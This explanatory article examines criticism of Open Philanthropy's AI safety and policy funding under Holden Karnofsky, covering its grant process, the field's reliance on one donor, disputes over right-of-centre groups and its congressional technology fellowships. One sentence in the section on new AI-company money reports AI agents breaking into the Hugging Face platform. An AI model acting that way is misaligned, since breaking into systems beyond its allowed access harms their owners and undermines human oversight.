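# Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI safety and policy under Holden Karnofsky

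## What was Open Philanthropy, and what did Holden Karnofsky control there?

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation that advised Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on how to give away most of their fortune. Its grants went to malaria prevention, farm animal welfare, housing reform and other causes. From 2015 it was also one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on catastrophic risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the organisation and ran it, at first alone and then jointly, until 2023. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

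Critics object to how much of AI safety research and AI policy came to rely on Open Philanthropy's money, and some blame Karnofsky personally. How much blame or credit he deserves depends on who could approve or stop grants, and in which years.

### How the money moved

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm, GiveWell Labs, that would consider any kind of giving in any field. GiveWell Labs partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012) that the two aimed to give away most of their net worth within their lifetimes. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and split from GiveWell on 1 June 2017.

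Open Philanthropy became a limited liability company at the split. Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that private foundation status would have limited the time staff could spend on anything other than grants to charities. A company's staff could also recommend investments, money for non-profits that lobby and, in some cases, political contributions. His example was support for district attorney candidates who favoured criminal justice reform. The change meant losing a tax deduction on the running costs. The company also stopped filing the tax forms that American non-profits file, though the non-profits that paid out the grants still did.

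The company employed staff but paid no grants itself. Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process in 2016, described its steps in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. A programme officer, the staff member in charge of one field, came across a promising person or group and decided whether to pursue it. The officer collected basic facts (the amount, its purpose, other possible funders and the risks) and asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest", so that applicants did not spend weeks on a proposal nobody wanted. The officer and the applicant worked out the details only after getting that permission. The officer then needed a further sign-off from senior programme staff or the leadership to recommend the grant.

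The recommendation then went to whichever body held the money. From mid-2015 that was mostly a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor pays into the account and advises on its use, but the charity legally owns the money and makes the final decision. By 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, the usual payers were the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds and two sister non-profits. Tuna and Moskovitz supplied most of the money whichever body paid, and they also covered the running costs.

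The programme officer, senior staff or the couple who supplied the money could therefore reject a grant, and Open Philanthropy never had the legal authority to make the final decision. Alexander Berger, who succeeded Karnofsky as chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the organisation recommends grants and does "not ultimately control" the couple's personal resources.

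That is true but can mislead, because Good Ventures had no employees of its own. Its founders could turn a recommendation down, but they had no separate staff to inform them about it. By Berger's account, their involvement also varied: in the earliest days approval meant an email to Tuna, later the staff settled some decisions on their own, and by 2024 the couple were taking a closer interest again. In June 2024, two months after Karnofsky left, Good Ventures announced that it would drop a handful of lines of work, worth less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

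For most of its history, the organisation operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Its leadership changed the name on 18 November 2025 largely because that description no longer fully applied. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that other donors gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement, compared with more than $4 billion from Tuna and Moskovitz over the years. During Karnofsky's time in charge, however, almost all of Open Philanthropy's money came from that couple.

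### What Karnofsky could decide

In June 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna were the two people who signed off on Open Philanthropy's grants. Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *Projects, People and Processes* that they tried to find programme officers who would make the decisions the two of them would make if they had more time and expertise, and then to defer to those officers.

Karnofsky and Tuna were trying out a rule of thumb, "50/40/10", for how much to defer to each officer. They wanted to understand fairly well, and feel excited about, at least half of the grants in an officer's portfolio. Another 40% could be grants they could imagine finding exciting if they knew more. On the last 10% they would defer entirely, even if they saw no case for a grant, provided the downside was manageable.

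So Karnofsky held something close to a veto, but he did not choose every grant. He acknowledged in the same essay that the more a funder defers to individuals, the more room it leaves for decisions based on "relationships rather than merit". Panels of reviewers who score proposals against fixed criteria, as at the US National Institutes of Health, would have reduced that risk. Karnofsky thought them too slow and rigid for "hits-based giving", which means backing many projects that may fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. A lot of the later criticism stems from this trade-off.

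Karnofsky was executive director at the time of the split and later took the title of chief executive. In June 2021 he made Berger co-chief executive and described how they would divide responsibilities in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice, which together accounted for more than half of the staff and the giving. Karnofsky kept responsibility for AI, biosecurity and the effort to increase the number of people working to safeguard the long-run future. Both men reported to the board.

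Berger reported that grantmaking on global catastrophic risks (chiefly AI and pandemics) rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the programme staff only doubled. By the end, each staff member was handling over three times as much money on average. Berger considered the slow hiring a mistake.

Karnofsky gave up control in stages. On 8 March 2023 he began a leave of absence, planned for about three months, to work on safety standards that AI companies might adopt, and Berger ran the organisation alone. Karnofsky did not return as co-CEO, and on 27 July he announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023) that he would stay on as director of AI strategy.

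Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking, although his title suggested that he steered AI grants. He gave confusion about this as his reason for leaving, and his marriage to the president of the AI company Anthropic made the confusion worse. His successor, Berger (2024), gave consistent dates in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, which describes Karnofsky as having helped to run the organisation through July 2023. Early in 2024, Howie Lempel became head of the catastrophic-risk side, and Berger's *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* introduced him as interim managing director. Lempel had led the organisation's first work on such risks in 2014 and had since run two of its major grantees.

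Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy on 29 April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie, a foreign policy think tank. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* profile, he works on designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary commitments meant to reduce the risks from its models as they grow more capable.

When Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff, he said that he would remain on the company's board "at least for the time being". In 2017 that board had consisted of Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Berger and Karnofsky. By May 2025 Open Philanthropy's governance page listed the other four but not him, and he was not on the board of the affiliated research non-profit either. He therefore gave up the seat at some point in the thirteen months after April 2024. He joined Anthropic during that period, and it is unclear whether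 the two roles overlapped. He is not listed on the board of the foundation that held the money. Good Ventures' *Our structure and leadership* page gives its members as Tuna, Moskovitz and the investor Divesh Makan.

Karnofsky's influence was probably greater than his posts and signatures suggest. In a farewell note, Berger wrote that Karnofsky had done far more than anyone else to shape the organisation's culture and views, and had led it to put much more weight on global catastrophes than it had at first. Berger was a friend, so the note is likely to be somewhat generous. But the shift did happen under Karnofsky, and the people he recruited stayed after he left.

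### Why AI, and what the grants bought

Much of the reasoning behind that shift came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of the movement's organisations, though many of its programmes had little to do with effective altruism. Fortune (2025) recounted that the movement came under scrutiny after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also funded work on AI risk.

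Open Philanthropy chose its causes by asking how many individuals a problem affects and how badly, how little other donors spend on it, and how much additional money could achieve. AI scored very high on the first criterion if one took the possibility of human extinction seriously at all. It also scored very high on the second, because almost no other grantmaker was funding AI safety when Open Philanthropy began doing so in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

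The third count was weaker for a long time. Berger thought it had improved by 2024 because governments had started to pass laws, hold summits and set up AI safety institutes.

Coefficient Giving also made an economic argument when it changed its name. A company that builds a more capable AI system collects the rewards at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Competition therefore leaves safety underfunded, and a donor who isn't seeking profit can fill the gap. Accepting this argument doesn't require caring about the far future. Karnofsky's own worry was more immediate. By early 2023, he thought AI that would transform the world might arrive within the decade, though he did not think it more likely than not.

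This work can't be checked the way a malaria programme can. Karnofsky conceded in 2021 that some key premises behind his side of it would probably not become very clear for decades. His team judged grants by how much they raised the chances of a good long-run future. Nobody can measure that directly, so decisions depended on the judgement of a few people, which is a large part of why outsiders care who those people were.

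The AI grants paid for several kinds of work:

- Technical research included alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and control (preventing damage even when they do not). An early grant to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the first dedicated round of academic grants in the field. In 2023 the organisation invited proposals for tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.
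- Training and recruitment covered university groups, career coaching, research mentorship and help for people changing careers, along with some media production.
- Policy work went through institutions and researchers studying how governments and companies should handle advanced AI.

Outsiders can see less of the reasoning behind individual grants than they once could. Open Philanthropy took its name partly from its unusual openness, and in its first years it wrote in detail about every grant. Toner noted that by March 2017 it was reserving longer write-ups for grants that were larger, more controversial or more interesting to its readers. When it changed its name in 2025, it also replaced its single central display of grants with a separate selection for each field.

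Looking back on 2023, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy's grantees had contributed to Britain's AI Safety Summit and the US executive order on AI, and that policymakers would have been slower to act without the organisation's efforts. He said its part in the year's events was "sometimes modest" and acknowledged that some people thought it had undue influence.

The complaints come from people who otherwise have little in common. Inside the AI safety field, including among grantees, the usual worry is funding concentration, in which one donor supplies so much of a field's money that its preferences are hard to escape. Researchers concerned with present harms such as bias and loss of privacy tend to object to Open Philanthropy's influence over AI policy in Washington. So do political opponents of AI regulation, who want nearly the opposite policies. Ethics watchdogs, often with support from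 the other critics, point to conflicts of interest, meaning personal or financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that could bias decisions.

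## Did AI safety research depend too much on one funder?

By 2023, when Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive, Open Philanthropy was directing more than half of the money that the main philanthropic funds gave to AI safety research. Many research groups got most of their budget from it. Hardly anyone disputes that this was a large share, but people disagree about what harm the dependence on one funder did, and whether anyone could have avoided it while so few other donors were interested.

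### How large the share was

Published estimates of Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding range from about a third to about 60%, mostly because they divide by different totals. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the share at 30 to 40% of tracked funding from all sources. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, an online reference page, gives about 55% in one place and about 60% of "external" funding in another. Both publications cite the same sum, $336 million.

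The $336 million is the total of the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database up to about 2023. It was roughly 12% of the $2.8 billion the organisation had given to all causes by then. The average grant was $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants. Half of them were below $257,000, so a few large grants made up much of the total. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* later mistakenly describes the $336 million as giving "across all causes", a total that was more than eight times as large.

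A running total for one donor cannot show that donor's share of anything. For that one needs a single year's figures for everybody. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, gave about $4.3 million. Adding other kinds of spending to the total lowers the share:

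| What the 2023 total includes | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| The three philanthropic funds | $80m | 57% |
| The above, plus safety teams inside four AI companies | $112m | 41% |
| The above, plus academic grants and small donors | $125m | 37% |
| The above, plus two grant schemes that AI companies announced late in the year | $145m | 32% |

So the high and low estimates can both be right. The figure for company teams is the least certain. It comes from multiplying guessed team sizes by salaries and doubling the result for overheads, which gives $32 million, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Longterm Wiki leaves company teams out. It estimates that Open Philanthropy gives $65 million a year out of a total of $120 million to $150 million. That is between 43% and 54%, so the 55% it reports holds only if the total is about $120 million, the bottom of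 its range.

The higher share is the relevant one for someone who wants to do safety research outside an AI company, because they can't use money that a company spends on its own staff. Even that share may understate the reliance on Open Philanthropy, which provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy rejected but the fund accepted would still have relied partly on Open Philanthropy's money.

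### What it meant for a single group

A research group can depend on one funder far more than the field as a whole does. In December 2024, an adviser who had just helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants estimated that groups able to take Good Ventures' money often got 80% of their funding from it.

Suppose a hypothetical group spends $2 million a year, has no reserves and gets 80% of its income from one donor. If the donor withdraws, the group keeps $400,000 a year, enough to cover 2.4 months of spending. A group of the same size that limits the donor to half its income would keep $1 million, enough for six months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund usually holds two grant rounds a year, so six months is about long enough to reach the next round, but a group with 2.4 months of funding may well close before then.

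Reserves change this a good deal. Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops ways to control AI systems even if they resist, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. It spent $2.9 million in 2024 and survived on its savings. Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million, but the tax filing does not show who stopped giving or why, and a large grant meant for several years can be recorded as one year's revenue. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave Redwood another $36 million, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The grant helped Redwood but hardly made it less dependent on the funder.

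Open Philanthropy tried to reduce the field's dependence on it. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 before it was renamed Coefficient Giving, the organisation acknowledged that funding was concentrated in its hands and that other funders could correct its blind spots. It said many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group caps Good Ventures' share of its funding at half, each dollar from another donor lets it accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy sometimes formalised this by offering to match other gifts one for one.

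But not every group can use a cap at the same time. If one donor supplies 57% of the money, grantees get an average of 57% of their money from that donor, weighted by budget. If one group is below that average, another must be above it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the non-profit behind the discussion site LessWrong, described a similar effect in 2024. He said that METR and the Alignment Research Center, which mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to prevent conflicts of interest, had absorbed a very large part of what other donors gave, leaving less for everyone else.

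The field could become less dependent on Open Philanthropy only if other donors gave more or Open Philanthropy gave less. Other donors were scarce in Karnofsky's time. The one rival that grew fast, Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, then closed that November when his exchange went bankrupt. Karnofsky is therefore hard to blame for the size of Open Philanthropy's share of funding, since smaller grants would have reduced it mainly by shrinking the field. He had more control over how many people decided where the money went.

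### One set of judgments

In 2023 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued that too few people decided which AI safety research got funded. The critic wrote that the best-funded alignment groups were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that close ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary to get a grant. The critic added that a single grantmaker could block a project that a respected researcher thought extremely valuable. They suggested "regranting", or giving many outsiders their own budgets to hand out.

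The evidence of favouritism was thin. Another user pointed out that the critic had listed only some of the groups with large grants. A further reply gave a more mundane explanation, that people who work on AI safety move to Berkeley because their colleagues are there. According to the same reply, regranting was unlikely to help much because the new grantmakers would probably be existing grant recipients. The complaint about the veto is harder to answer, because Karnofsky had designed the system to rely on individual judgment.

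Open Philanthropy's own admissions are better evidence that relying on one funder did harm. It said in 2025 that it had been slow to act on its view that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more productive. In 2024 its website listed only two grantmakers for such research. It then invited proposals and sped up approvals, and its technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some of that research could presumably have started sooner with a second donor of similar size, though the small AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did pay for some of it. Karnofsky was no longer in charge by 2024, but the staff shortage dated back to his tenure.

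In 2026 a philanthropy adviser made a more general case, comparing Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The adviser argued that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as big. Whether a field is too concentrated depends on whether another funder could become a group's main funder if the current one left, not just on how many funders it has. For many grantees, no other funder could. The adviser disclosed running a fund that would benefit from more diverse giving.

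A second funder can support good projects that the first wrongly rejects. Suppose each funder wrongly rejects 40% of good projects, and their mistakes are independent. Adding a second funder would then cut the share of good projects that go unfunded from 40% to 16% (0.4 × 0.4), because a project would go without money only if both rejected it.

The same arithmetic can count against having more funders. If each independently makes the mistake of approving a harmful project 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of *n* funders pays for it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one funder, 19% for two and 79% for fifteen. The most optimistic funder decides for everyone, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. The adviser proposed a handful of large funders who compare notes. That would help, but funders who compare notes or hire from the same small circle also start to make the same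 mistakes. Whether a second funder is worth having depends on how independent it is and how much worse it is to fund a harmful project than to miss a good one.

### Were grantees afraid to speak?

A group that depends on one donor has a reason not to annoy it. The adviser who wanted a second Coefficient Giving recalled strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. In 2024, Habryka went further, writing that Open Philanthropy avoided people who might say something controversial. He said it never stated this as a rule, but grantees who didn't pick up on it would get less money.

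After Coefficient Giving declined a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a safety start-up, the start-up's founder wrote in May 2026 that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", as quoted in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The founder was not a neutral witness, having been rejected, and the large AI companies had by then released features similar to Coordinal's, which would be a fair reason to decline the request.

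Open Philanthropy's staff said they were happy to work with their critics. Habryka thought this was true of the staff but much less true of Good Ventures, whose approval a grant still needed. A staff member also compiled examples of employees and grantees criticising leading AI companies. The list at first included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded, but the staff corrected the error. The examples addressed a slightly different criticism, since a grantee can criticise OpenAI freely and still be careful about criticising its own funder.

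All of this evidence is anecdotal, and fear of this kind is hard to measure because people who feel it tend to keep quiet. The incentive is real enough that someone has probably responded to it, but we don't know how often anyone changed a paper or dropped a project because of it.

### The dispute over right-of-centre groups

Habryka argued that one donor's refusal to fund something mattered a great deal in AI safety because the field had few donors. In a LessWrong comment, which another user had reposted in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* by 6 November 2024, he wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party. He thought groups that wanted to work with Republicans would therefore keep their distance, and that AI policy would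 become more partisan. Habryka called the comment speculative, and he had a stake in the matter because his organisation, Lightcone, had lost its own funding.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants, responded on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), which aimed to correct misconceptions about what the organisation funded. When readers pressed him, he partly confirmed the charge, saying that Good Ventures had indicated it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said the limits were fuzzy and nowhere near as strict as Habryka had claimed. He added that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such groups to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but that it had not found enough promising groups to fund after years of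 looking.

Habryka replied that the other donors hardly counted, because Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, and figures published later mostly support him. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50%, so the 2024 total was probably around $650 million. Other donors gave over $100 million of that, or about 15%. Habryka wanted to exclude gifts that those donors would have made anyway, which would bring Good Ventures' share closer to his 95%, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

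He was less successful at predicting who could get money. He guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research would be turned down if it applied, but a year later it received $36 million.

Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, more than six months before this exchange. One participant on LessWrong guessed that his departure had caused the new caution, calling him the most politically strategic leader the organisation had had. By Habryka's account, Good Ventures had almost never rejected a recommendation in earlier years, so under Karnofsky the limits on grants came mainly from his staff. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about how he ran the organisation, though it shows a risk in the arrangement he helped to build.

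The donor's limits affected more than conservative groups. The December 2024 adviser estimated that organisations outside Good Ventures' scope could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round, they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective to win a grant. Coefficient Giving later put the gap higher, saying it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. It was appealing for donors at the time, so the upper end deserves some doubt. Before Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre proposals case by case.

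### New money from AI companies

By 2026 the field had several more large donors. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled that year, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and expects them to reach $1 billion in 2026. It expects funding from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to grow from $60 million to $350 million over the same period. It also expects funding from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, to grow from nothing to $250 million.

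Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the money from all the listed funders in 2025 and a forecast 56% in 2026. These figures are rough, include some double counting, and cover more kinds of work than the 2023 totals. The 2026 share could also be much lower. Berger warned in his letter that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not grow dramatically that year. If they stayed at $400 million and the other funders gave as much as expected, its share would be 34%.

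Habryka runs one of the new funds, Lightcone Commons, which plans to give away about $20 million in 2026. Its first backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz, so Moskovitz is now helping one of his sharper critics run a separate grant process.

Berger told Smith that people made rich by AI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He relied on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would give $37 billion. The forecast covers all causes, not only AI safety, and assumes that donors spend much faster than most foundations do. It also depended on both companies going public, which neither had done when the interview appeared in September 2026.

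New donors would spread decisions more widely only if they took advice from different people. Berger described Anthropic's donors as a "bunch of individuals", and Longterm Wiki finds documented links to effective altruism for only two of the company's seven founders. Yet Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the money, though Berger insists that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Experienced grantmakers are also scarce. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen working on AI safety worldwide, so many new donors could easily end up relying on the same few people.

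Their wealth would also come from the same source, AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how investors value these companies. For example, OpenAI called in Redwood after AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the philanthropy that funds Redwood hopes to grow with money from AI fortunes. Moskovitz's money came mostly from Facebook, although he also has a stake in Anthropic. Donors whose wealth is mainly in AI shares would have less to give if those shares crashed, and more to lose if the research they funded led to strict limits on the companies.

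## Did Open Philanthropy's money give it undue influence over AI policy in Washington?

From about 2019, Open Philanthropy funded think tanks that advise the US government on AI, and from 2022 it also paid for technology specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that this let one donor shape AI policy from the inside with little public notice. There is good evidence that the money put people close to decisions, but much weaker evidence that it changed any particular law. The clearest case of influence came through a think tank.

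### How a fellowship worked

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for its first class of 15 technology policy fellows. That is about $191,000 per fellow, though the sum also covered running costs and grants to some host organisations. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar bodies, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, where one worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and the other for a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Karnofsky was then in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI and biosecurity, the fellowship's two subjects.

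Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, had earlier helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he met many people there who understood the technology but had no policy experience, and that he had few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy housed the project until he could set up a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

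Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* page describes the process for the second class. Successful applicants bound for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, and those bound for Congress trained full-time for three. They then had to find a host, with introductions and interview coaching from the programme. Most fellows received $105,000 a year plus $15,000 for health care, and recent graduates received $70,000. The host supervised the fellow, and the two agreed on what the fellow would work on. Open Philanthropy kept a say in whether a placement was extended, which also required the agreement of the host and the fellow.

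The text of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, clearly supports only the placements in agencies, though news reports usually cite the Act as the legal basis for those in Congress too. The Act lets a "Federal agency" borrow staff from universities and certain non-profits for up to two years, with a possible two-year extension. Its definition covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a few legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress, but does not mention senators' offices or committees. The government's personnel office may add "similar" legislative agencies, but a senator's office isn't much like the Library of Congress. Fellows in Congress work under House and Senate ethics rules.

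### The Politico investigation

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October 2023, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy's money was paying more than a dozen fellows. Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators leading on AI legislation for majority leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, although Young's worked on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme that would require companies to get government permission to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows had also gone to the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and three federal departments.

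Think tanks received far more than the fellows did. CSET got $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and these two grants made up almost all its funding. RAND, a much older research organisation, got $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risk and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The CSET and RAND grants together were about 39 times the size of the 2022 fellowship grant. The Center for a New American Security received several grants, including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing. Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, alone or jointly, when CSET got its money. The RAND grants came just after he went on leave in March 2023, though his staff may well have been preparing them before then.

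Bordelon also obtained an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023 to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He said that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the document was not yet final and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. RAND received the first of its two grants that year in the same month as the email, so Alstott had probably formed his views before the money could have changed them. But because about 40 staffers had already seen the plan, it could influence policy even though it was unfinished.

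### Ethics and disclosure

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit it. He and other critics suspected a financial motive because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, denied any such motive. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected that paying fellows through an intermediary, Horizon, looked like an attempt to mask where they came from. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC supplying foreign policy staff through a supposedly independent foundation.

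Zwetsloot answered that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. Horizon's policy is to refuse donors who want to use the fellowship to get specific policy outcomes.

Stretton's standard is close to the Senate's own. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* bars fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. If "interests" includes the causes a donor cares about, an AI fellow funded mostly by Moskovitz would seem to break the rule. But that reading would also bar many other fellowships, since few organisations pay for fellows in fields they don't care about. If only financial interests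 count, or if Horizon counts as the funder, the arrangement seems acceptable. Nobody in the dispute produced a ruling on which reading is correct.

Skaggs had a stronger case on disclosure, though "mask" overstates it. Open Philanthropy's own grant page lists all 15 fellows in the first class and their hosts. The official forms are less helpful. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* explains that Senate offices must report who pays a fellow, but may name a body such as Horizon without saying where its money came from. The House required no such reports. POGO also examined 230 Senate placements made through the American Association for the Advancement of Science from 2008 to 2018, and found that only 30% of the fellows had filed both required forms. POGO has its own fellows in Congress, but it publishes what it pays them and bars them from work that would benefit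 it.

Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings compiled on Grantable's page *Horizon Institute for Public Service* later provided part of the answer. They show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39%. That share is a minimum, because another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which run donor-advised funds, and the original donors can't be identified from the total.

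Horizon and Open Philanthropy also said they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect any particular worldview. These statements are compatible, because someone can be interested in a risk and still think it small. The denial is harder to reconcile with the call for the second class, *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. It listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities" first among three selection criteria. That criterion was a filter, even if it left room for disagreement, but it dates from when the programme was inside Open Philanthropy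 and doesn't show how Horizon chose people afterwards.

Levine and Zwetsloot correctly pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional fellows. Some of those groups have clearer conflicts of interest. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described six AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices that October, including those of Heinrich and Rounds. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had proposed the program. Horizon also contributed $150,000. AAAS said that the companies had no say in which fellows were chosen or where they were placed.

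Horizon's critics have a stronger case when they compare it with TechCongress, which had sent nearly 100 fellows to Congress since late 2015. TechCongress started with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but later stopped taking corporate money and turned to foundations such as Knight and Ford. Its founder, Travis Moore, considers it a red flag when an applicant wants to work only on AI. Horizon concentrates on AI and biotechnology, the fields its largest known donor worries about most. Private funding for fellows was therefore common in Washington, but it was less common for a program to have both a narrow subject and a dominant donor with strong views on it.

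### Did distant risks crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She thought the researchers and civil rights groups working on those problems had far less money and were far less organised than Open Philanthropy's network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress has little time for technology, so it might pass one AI law and move on, and whatever that law left out would wait for years.

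Hiday replied for RAND that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. CSET's spokeswoman, Tessa Baker, said the centre chose its own research and some of its staff emphasised present harms. Zwetsloot cited auditing AI tools for equity as an example of Horizon fellows' work.

These replies show that the same institutions can study both kinds of harm, but Venkatasubramanian hadn't really denied that. His point was about the attention of Congress. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is some evidence against crowding out, because it dealt with harms to society as well as with the most capable models. Republicans later attacked it for both. But a president can cover many subjects in one order, while Congress has to choose which bills get time on the floor. It is plausible that catastrophic-risk bills crowded out others there,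 but nobody has shown that lawmakers dropped a bill on bias or privacy because a catastrophic-risk bill took its place.

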